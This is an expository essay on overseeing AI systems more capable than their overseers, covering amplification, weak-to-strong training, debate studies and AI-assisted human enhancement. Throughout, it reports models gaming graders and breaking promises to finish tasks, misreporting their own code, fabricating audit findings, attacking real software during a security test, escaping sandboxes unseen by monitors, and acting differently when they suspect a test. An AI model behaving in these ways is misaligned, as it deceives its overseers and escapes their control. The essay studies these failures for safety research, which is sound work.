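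Suppose each person may ask five helpers. The amount of human work behind an answer then grows quickly:

| Cycle | Who produces the answers that the model learns from | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person alone | 1 |
| 2 | One person and five copies of the model from cycle 1 | 1 + 5 × 1 = 6 |
| 3 | One person and five copies of the model from cycle 2 | 1 + 5 × 6 = 31 |
| 4 | One person and five copies of the model from cycle 3 | 1 + 5 × 31 = 156 |

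The fourth cycle corresponds to a tree with three layers below the first person and 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 people in total. The model is trained to reproduce in one step what these people would have produced together, although only one real person works on each question. By the tenth cycle, the tree would contain about 2.4 million people. These totals assume that distillation loses nothing, which is unlikely.

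Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* why this might be safe. With perfect imitation, the model would behave like an enormous tree of humans consulting one another. All the intelligence would come from people whom developers could choose and instruct. Real training is finite, however, and a model can learn to give the tree's answers because those answers serve a different objective.

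Hubinger therefore considers having a person with a copy of the previous model inspect the new one for signs of deception whenever developers change what the model is imitating. This is very close to having each level overseen by the one before. The inspector is at least as capable as the system that the new model learned to imitate, but the new model can still become more capable than the inspector by finding a more compact way to reach the same answers. Hubinger also warns that a deceptive model might hide its faults even from a stronger inspector.

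### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small algorithmic problems. In one, which can be pictured as repeatedly shuffling a pack of 64 cards by a fixed rule, the model has to say where a given card will be after, for example, 40 shuffles. An overseer splits this question by asking where the card will be after 20 shuffles, and then where a card starting from that position will be after 20 more.

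At first the model's answers were useless, and the overseer could answer questions about only two or three shuffles, by looking up single moves. Once the model had learned to answer those, the overseer could combine its answers to handle four to seven shuffles, and so on up to 63. The model was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was copying.

The overseer was a short program written for each problem, not a person. The researchers trained a second model to predict the program's decisions so they would not have to consult the program each time. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program, depending on the problem, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Models trained with iterated amplification learned almost as quickly as those trained the ordinary way, but used about twice as much computation per question.

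A model can learn from targets built partly out of its own earlier answers without training breaking down, and showing it how to split a problem can take far fewer examples than showing it the solutions. The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen problems a program could split, so their results did not show whether people can split interesting real-world problems.

### A person who stays the same and a person who improves

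In iterated amplification, the helpers improve but the human's own ability never changes. The alternating procedure also aims to make the human more capable, so that the overseer in the third round can understand things nobody could have understood in the first.

| | Iterated amplification | Alternating procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | The model whose copies help the person | The person and the model |
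| What it gains | It needs no new way of enhancing people, and its standard for a good answer comes from people whom the process has not altered | One mind can take in more of a problem, so it may notice faults that appear only when the pieces come together |
| What else it must assume | Hard questions split into pieces that ordinary people can handle, and distillation keeps the quality of the answers | Enhancement works, comes soon enough, and leaves people's values and judgment sound |

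The alternating procedure is almost the same as amplification if the only human enhancement is an AI assistant, because a person who uses the last machine to help judge the next one is doing amplification. The procedure offers something new only if some of the gain remains when the person works without the assistant.

Developers could also combine amplification with human enhancement. If one enhanced person could do alone what an ordinary person does with five helpers, the 156-person tree would shrink to 31 people. Each person would see more of the problem, and less would depend on one helper's summary of another's work. Amplification could provide oversight while people wait for enhancement, which would probably take much longer to develop than another assistant.

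### Students that outgrow their teachers

A supervisor may not need to improve if the student already knows most of what it needs. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman machine. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then used those labels, mistakes included, to *fine-tune* the large model, which means training an already trained model further for a particular purpose. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers.

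They measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a score on the task and the ceiling is what the large model achieves with correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that does no better than its supervisor has recovered none of it.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to encourage GPT-4 to make confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. They attribute this to the knowledge a large model already has from pretraining, which means even faulty labels can be enough to show it which task to do.

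They also tried a chain of intermediate model sizes, the part of their work most like the alternating procedure. The supervisor trains a somewhat larger model, which labels examples for a still larger one, and so on up to the strongest. This was their best method on chess puzzles, but other methods did better on the language questions and on *reward modelling*, in which a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to an overseer's job, and weak supervision worked particularly badly on it.

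Burns and colleagues point out that the comparison with real oversight is imperfect. Their large models had learned from human-written text, which contains many examples of human-level work on these tasks. No comparable supply of superhuman work exists, so superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. A future machine will also have learned a great deal about human mistakes and might easily reproduce them, whereas GPT-4 probably learned little about the mistakes a small model makes. The researchers could also check their methods against correct answers, which overseers of a superhuman machine often won't have.

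### When a question will not split

Iterated amplification fails if a problem needs something that no collection of small steps can supply. Hubinger's example is a flash of insight. If people sometimes solve hard problems through insight, and a tree of people passing notes cannot, the model trained on the tree won't learn to solve them that way either.

Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a question among copies of the model only has to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can learn from their work and carry that gain into the next cycle. At 10% a cycle, performance would double in about eight cycles if distillation lost nothing. The copies can work one after another, and the person doesn't have to manage their careers or rivalries. Many human organisations outperform individuals despite having those problems.

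This answer is reasonable for the transit system, where costs and risks can be studied fairly separately. It is less convincing for a proof or a computer program in which every part looks right but the parts do not fit together. A person who could understand the whole would have a real advantage there, which is probably the best argument for enhancing the overseer as well as adding helpers.

Even when a question can be split, mistakes in the pieces are a further problem. If an answer depends on all 156 pieces and each is right 99% of the time, the whole answer is right only about 21% of the time. An overseer can reduce these errors by asking for the same thing in more than one way. In the 2018 problem of finding the shortest path through a network, the program compared two suggestions for the next step and returned a question mark when the answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Such checks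 work best when errors are independent, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake.

### Errors that training copies forward

Each cycle of distillation trains the next model to imitate the last system, which can include its mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on how well a strong student can do with a weak teacher. The main constraints are the quality of the teacher and the training objective. The teacher also needs to be well calibrated, meaning that when it is 80% confident it is right about 80% of the time. A student trained for too long will begin to fit the teacher's errors.

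The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount they disagree:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its teacher perfectly gains nothing, so the next machine is useful only where it departs from its overseers' judgment. The overseers may not be able to tell whether a particular departure is an improvement, and the theorem's assumptions might not hold for a machine that is trying to mislead them.

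One remedy is to use several teachers. *EnsemW2S* (2024) trains a group of weak models and combines their predictions token by token before passing them to the student. This improves the student's performance on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. A large population of overseers from the previous level could serve as such a group.

A student model can pick up a misaligned teacher's traits even after developers have removed the teacher's visibly bad outputs from the training data, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans. The traits can survive in subtler patterns and stay hidden until something triggers them. They can also appear in one student but not in another. Distilling the same teacher into two unrelated models and comparing them might therefore reveal a problem, but the teacher could still be misaligned even if neither student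 showed the traits.

This risk already exists because distillation is common. Lambert (2026) writes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that developers now train separate specialist teachers for different subjects and then distil them into a single final model, and lists DeepSeek V4 and recent GPT models among the examples. Most of the teachers' extra ability comes from reinforcement learning, so any bad habits they learn from it could reach the final model too.

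### A model that learns to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually another program or model, scores each attempt. Developers want the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one do the same things. They behave differently when the grader makes a mistake or is absent.

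Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows the wishes of its graders or those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believed each preferred. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders favour one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership favours the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies behave differently, the size and direction of the difference show whose wishes the model follows.

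Two copies of the model read about the same behaviours but different grader preferences. This rules out the simpler explanation that reading about a behaviour makes a model more likely to show it. The grader's preference is kept out of the prompt because capable models tend to suspect a test and answer accordingly.

They applied the method to *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training, from a run of OpenAI's o3. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, and then finds that it cannot finish its task without the tool. The model broke its promise this often:

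| What the model believes the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any of the documents. Its behaviour improved when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly preferred that it complete the task. Honesty that depends on the grader might not last once the model believes that nobody is grading.

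Højmark and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern with harmless choices of coding style. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed comparatively little. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points for this version and 33 for the original model.

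The o3 checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused run without safety training, so they are not the model that OpenAI released. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The amount or variety of training may explain the difference, but nobody has shown this yet.

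Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test such explanations, using a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* gives a theoretical reason to suspect that varied training favors reward-seeking. In its simple mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

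In an invented example of how this could happen, each successful attempt multiplies the odds of the habit behind it by 1.05. A trick that works in only one training environment starts at odds of 1 to 100, and a general habit of working out what the grader will reward starts at 1 to a million. With one environment, the trick reaches even odds first, after about 94 successes compared with about 283 for the general habit. With 100 environments, each requires its own trick, and bringing all the tricks to even odds takes about 9,400 successes. The general habit still takes only about 283, because success in any environment strengthens it. Lambert estimates that current training uses around a million environments.

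If enhanced people make fewer mistakes when they design and correct the grader, scoring well and doing the task properly will coincide more often. But this doesn't address how the model behaves when it predicts that it won't be graded, and the better it predicts its overseers, the less their ratings reveal about its motives. The usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training examples on which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will work here, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will get full marks on the new examples too.

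Punishing the misbehaviour that overseers catch can also backfire. Hubinger considered training a model to lower its overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He saw a good reason to intervene during training, because a model that has already become deceptive may hide the evidence. But a model that seeks reward could lower the estimate by learning what alarms the overseer and avoiding only that.

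Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a way to avoid teaching this lesson. When a monitor catches the model cheating, their method stores what the model learns from that attempt in a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. This can remove even kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. So far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

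Having the grader compare attempts, instead of scoring each one separately, can also help. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they scored each investigation separately, it learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included some models with no hidden behaviours. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. Training can therefore close some of the gap between a weaker overseer and a stronger model, but the overseer can also learn to get high scores from its own grader without investigating well.

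In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues recommend testing checkpoints for reward-seeking throughout training instead of waiting for the finished model. In the alternating procedure, the previous-level overseers could do this before the new machine helps enhance anyone. If the difference between the two copies grew, as it did in o3, they could stop and return to an earlier checkpoint.

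## Testing the new machine before relying on it

Testing matters more than usual in the alternating procedure because the machine will help redesign its overseers' abilities, and bad advice could damage the judgment they need to recognize it as bad.

Before using a machine this way, its overseers would need good evidence for three things:

- **Its advice is honest.** It reports what it has found, including doubts and any facts that count against its own proposal.
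- **People can find its errors.** Even an honest machine is sometimes wrong.
- **It behaves well whether or not anyone is watching.** It will give most of its advice after the tests are over.

### How easily people can check the work

The most favourable case is a machine-checked proof. The machine writes the proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Overseers have to trust the checking program, but they don't have to follow the argument or trust the machine that wrote it, so a large gap in ability between them and the machine does little harm here.

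*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years, and the one for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. People still have to check that the theorem covers what they care about. For example, one of the new proofs shows that certain single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault.

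Ordinary code is harder to check, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. The machine's own description of its code may not help. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming through attempts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, and at first concluding that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model, Claude Fable 5.2, had misreported numbers in its own code, and the differences changed what the code did.

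Research advice is even harder to test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, argues that a human check is limited by what the reviewer can observe. A result can look sound when a person approves it and still rest on bad reasoning. The quality of advice about which explanation to believe or which experiment to run also depends on the alternatives the machine left out, and no program can list those.

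Suppose the machine proposes a brain treatment that improves memory within weeks but might affect judgment years later. If the treatment harms one person in a hundred, a trial of 300 people has a 95% chance of including at least one person it will harm. But if the harm takes five years to appear, a one-year trial will miss it however many people take part. Judgment is also harder to score than memory, and people whose judgment has worsened may be sure it has improved.

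The overseers could still check parts of the proposal, such as its chemistry, statistics and animal results. They could also have the machine predict what the trial will show after three months and after a year. Accurate predictions would be a reason to trust it more about the fifth year, though not a strong one if the late effects have a different cause from the early ones.

### Questions with known answers

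The simplest test is to ask the machine questions whose answers the testers know and the machine does not. To test its research advice, they could have it predict the results of finished but unpublished studies. This would show how often it is right and whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

Testers can't check the machine's answers to questions nobody has answered, which are the main reason for building it. People disagree about how far good performance on checkable questions carries over to the rest. A sceptic would point out that a reward-seeking machine needs to be right only where its graders can check. A more hopeful view is that testers can also study how the machine reasons, for example whether it changes its mind in response to new evidence as a careful person would. If it does, then after thinking for a long time it might reach roughly the conclusions that people would reach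 with much more time. But this assumes that the machine isn't reasoning carefully only because it is being tested.

Researchers can also use known answers to test the overseers. They can give non-experts questions that specialists have settled and see whether a machine's help leads them to the right answers. This is called *sandwiching*, because the machine's ability lies between the non-experts' and the specialists'.

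### People judging work beyond their expertise

Much of the recent work builds on Khan and colleagues (2024), who compared debate between two models with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan's judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so the judges became less accurate as the consultants improved. Stronger debaters, by contrast, helped weaker judges.

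Khan's debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In their review of the field, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note that in later work without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat simply asking the judge (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

Recchia and colleagues wanted a more realistic test, so their model gave the answer it favoured. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and chose questions so that it was right on 75% of them. In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. In the second, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. They read an answer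 from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited more than 420 people to answer a set of 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual claims, long texts and spotting deception. On the questions where their model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, they tested giving participants extra help by showing them the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

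Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Study | Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Model's own accuracy |
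|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia, first study | Conversation with the model | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Recchia, second study | The model's answer, then online research | 73% (ten other people, online research only) | 74% | 75% |
| Xu, hardest questions | Two likely answers with explanations | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Carro | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Not applicable |
| Carro | One adviser assigned a side | 51.3% | 48.8% | 50% by design |

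In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people did much better with help than without it, but they would have done even better by accepting every answer the model gave. In Xu and colleagues' study, people with help beat the model by 0.6 points, which is too little to mean much. A person who only copies the model adds nothing to its safety, so the important cases are those where the model is wrong.

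### How help misled people

In Xu and colleagues' study, seeing the two suggested answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's preferred answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Participants tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, and they used the suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions.

Doing more research didn't solve this. After 20 minutes online, the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that people treated support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model, but they were no more accurate than the others. Specialists judged only about 40% of these questions likely to help a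 non-expert.

The ten people who researched without AI help were about as accurate on average as the 106 who had it, but their scores varied widely. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had help, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the results suggest that some overseers should form their own view before they see the machine's.

People sometimes caught the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations from the first study in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer. Looking for contradictions would work less well on a machine that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

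In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but lowered it by about 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and made no difference on any of the three tests of spotting deception, the skill most relevant to testing honesty. Given a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. This is a problem for iterated amplification, which depends on splitting questions well.

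People tended to be better at recognising social manipulation and familiar patterns of everyday fraud, while the model tended to be better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. Combining them should therefore help, but someone has to know when to rely on each. On the deception tests, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

### Expert review with an older machine's help

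All the studies in the table used laypeople. In the alternating procedure, specialists could review the new machine's work with help from the machine approved in the previous round. That older machine has passed its own tests, and it may have less incentive to defend the new machine's answers than the new machine does.

The evidence on such assistants is mixed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out mistakes, improved the work of individual reviewers, but reviewers working with it did no better than the model alone. The same overview reports that reviewers relied on the model less heavily and did better when they saw its evidence without its verdict. The previous-level overseers could easily adopt that rule.

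An older machine may share the new one's blind spots, especially if developers trained one on the other's output. A human specialist, such as a neurologist, can check a proposed treatment against what the field already knows, but the most valuable proposals would probably go beyond that.

### Debate before a less able judge

Debate gives the judge a reason to doubt each answer, which may be why it helped people in Carro and colleagues' study when a single adviser did not. Still, 57.6% accuracy is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and is too low to justify approving a brain treatment.

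Combining people's answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled the answers and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards made no further difference. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, though only about 28% of judgments reached that level. Overseers could approve only the proposals they are confident about and treat the rest as undecided.

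Weaker AI models were less dependable judges than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no significant change when they judged without being told what to believe.

Adding copies of the same judge didn't help either. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time during discussion, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so minority judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one. A group of overseers should probably not rely on copies of one assistant.

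These results are also relevant to the debate game of Engels and colleagues, in which stronger judges did better. Recchia and colleagues suspect that those judges may have known more of the answers, because the questions didn't get harder as the judges got stronger. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how well a judge can evaluate an argument on a subject they don't understand. Debate is also limited when nobody knows the truth. If neither debater knows what effects a treatment will have in ten years, the judge can only choose the more persuasive guess.

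### When the machine suspects a test

In a behavioural test, testers give the machine a chance to do something wrong, such as cheating or hiding a mistake, and record what it does. This can reveal bad behaviour, but it is much less useful for confirming good behaviour if the machine can recognise a test.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider that possibility and still act as it otherwise would, so testers also need to know whether the suspicion changes its behaviour.

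Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

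peralice tried to measure the effect directly in one environment that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, even though it rarely cheated in environments designed as traps.

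If a machine can recognize most tests, passing them can be weak evidence that it is trustworthy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a machine is trustworthy. If it is untrustworthy, it recognizes 96% of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in the rest. It then has a 66% chance of passing ten tests in a row (0.96^10), so ten passes raise the probability that the machine is trustworthy from 50% to only about 60%. A hundred passes would raise it to 98%, but only if each test had an independent chance of going unrecognized. In practice, the tests that the machine mistakes for real use may be the ones that give it little opportunity to do harm.

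Asking the machine what it would do is no substitute for testing it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI security test. In simulated repeats, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation.

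Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe the situation isn't real. Good behaviour under that belief deserves less weight, because a machine that behaves well only when watched would also behave well in the test.

### Reading the machine's reasoning and internal activity

Overseers can also examine how the machine produces its behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often have another model read this reasoning along with a record of the actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can use such evidence to tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

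Written reasoning is becoming less informative because models can do more without it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

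AISI also instructed models to try to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, also excluding refusals. With refusals included, Mythos 5.2's rate was about 16%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI's researchers had expected monitoring to become less effective, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they anticipated.

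*Interpretability* research examines the activity inside a model's neural network to avoid relying on what the model writes. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team sought a full account of how such networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months, partly because more of a model's thinking goes unwritten. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey reports that a full account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

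These tools can already detect things a model does not write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. But approving a machine requires confidence that it has no hidden aim, and a tool that finds nothing may have missed something. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by training models with known hidden aims and counting how many the tool misses. That estimate might be too low for aims that nobody planted, because researchers would not know what to look for.

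### A low risk for the wrong reason

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed how well the evidence supported this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), and agreed with it as a best guess. METR based its conclusion mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training.

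METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An early round could perhaps go ahead on such grounds, because a machine with limited abilities can do only limited damage. The argument gets weaker with every round, since each new machine is more capable than the last. It is also weaker for a machine that designs enhancements, because a single bad recommendation could do lasting harm if people accept it. Until the overseers have better evidence that the new machine is honest, they could restrict it to work they can check, such as proofs and code, and not let it choose treatments for them.

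## Using the machine to raise human ability

Overseers can use a machine to raise human ability even if they trust it only on work they can check. It can help with research and teach subjects that specialists already understand. Drugs, implants and genetic changes require much more trust.

### Three kinds of improvement

People use "enhancement" for three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A person can read a Japanese newspaper with a translation app, or learn Japanese and read it without the app. A person whose memory had improved would learn Japanese faster, and then Korean too.

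| Kind of improvement | How to test for it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted performance: better results while using a tool | Compare people with and without the tool | Weston and Foerster's co-improvement, and amplification |
| Retained skill: better results after the tool is gone | Take the tool away and test again, preferably months later | Previous-level overseers who must judge a machine independently |
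| Changed capacity: a lasting change in the brain | Test people on unfamiliar material long after the treatment | Cortese's scheme, and any plan that relies on people far more intelligent than anyone alive |

Engelbart wanted the first two together, and the alternating procedure could also begin with both. An overseer who has only the first depends on the tool, and on whoever controls it, for every judgment an ordinary person could not make. Retained skill removes some of that dependence, but it probably can't keep people's abilities close to the machines' for many rounds, because even a very well-taught person can understand only so much.

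### Working with an assistant

An AI assistant is the quickest route. It can help from the first day, and it gets better with each new machine.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (SD) better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The SD measures how spread out scores are. Someone who starts in the middle of a group and improves by 0.3 SD overtakes about 12% of it.

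The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between options, and the combination did better in tasks where they created something. Adding AI also helped more when the people were already better than the AI. This is discouraging for oversight, which mostly consists of decisions about a system that is better than its overseer. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many used much simpler AI than today's.

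In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. *IACDM* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2025) considered the developers' poor estimates a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

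A later re-analysis, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), supports that caution. Using a stricter method for small samples, it puts AI's effect between 0.2% less time and 41.6% more, so AI may have made no difference. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, the same data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

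METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If people who have used an assistant for a year won't work without it, it is hard to find out what they can still do alone.

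*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found an average gain of 0.33 SD. The gain was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments, 0.19 SD in companies and 0.01 SD in open-source projects, and the last two did not differ significantly from zero. The average hardly changed as the researchers added studies from 2022 to 2025, even though the models improved greatly. The search for studies ended in December 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that developers use now.

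*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, describes more recent data from software that tracks the work of a panel of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, the individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than the gains.

That pattern matters for oversight because someone has to check the extra output. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) cites field experiments in which developers completed 26% more tasks with AI. If the same reviewers have to check 26% more work in the same hours, each piece gets about 21% less time. The paper also cites a study in which people who worked with an autonomous agent reported understanding the work less well than people who used AI that left more steps to them. They may have produced more, but they would have been less able to notice faults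 in it.

### Teaching

A tutor should leave students more capable after the lesson ends. Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies with a total of 1,069 students learning to program. When students could use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.76 SD higher than those who had learned without it. When they could not, the difference was −0.06 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero, so on average learning with AI had not improved their own skill.

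Results from 2026 suggest that whether AI raises students' ability depends on how schools use it. The largest gain in a school trial came from Sierra Leone, where teachers built half of their mathematics lessons around an AI tutor, according to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) gave remedial pupils in Tennessee the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, and followed them for two years.

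Two trials at universities reached opposite results. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues added a chatbot to courses at the University of Maryland. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes.

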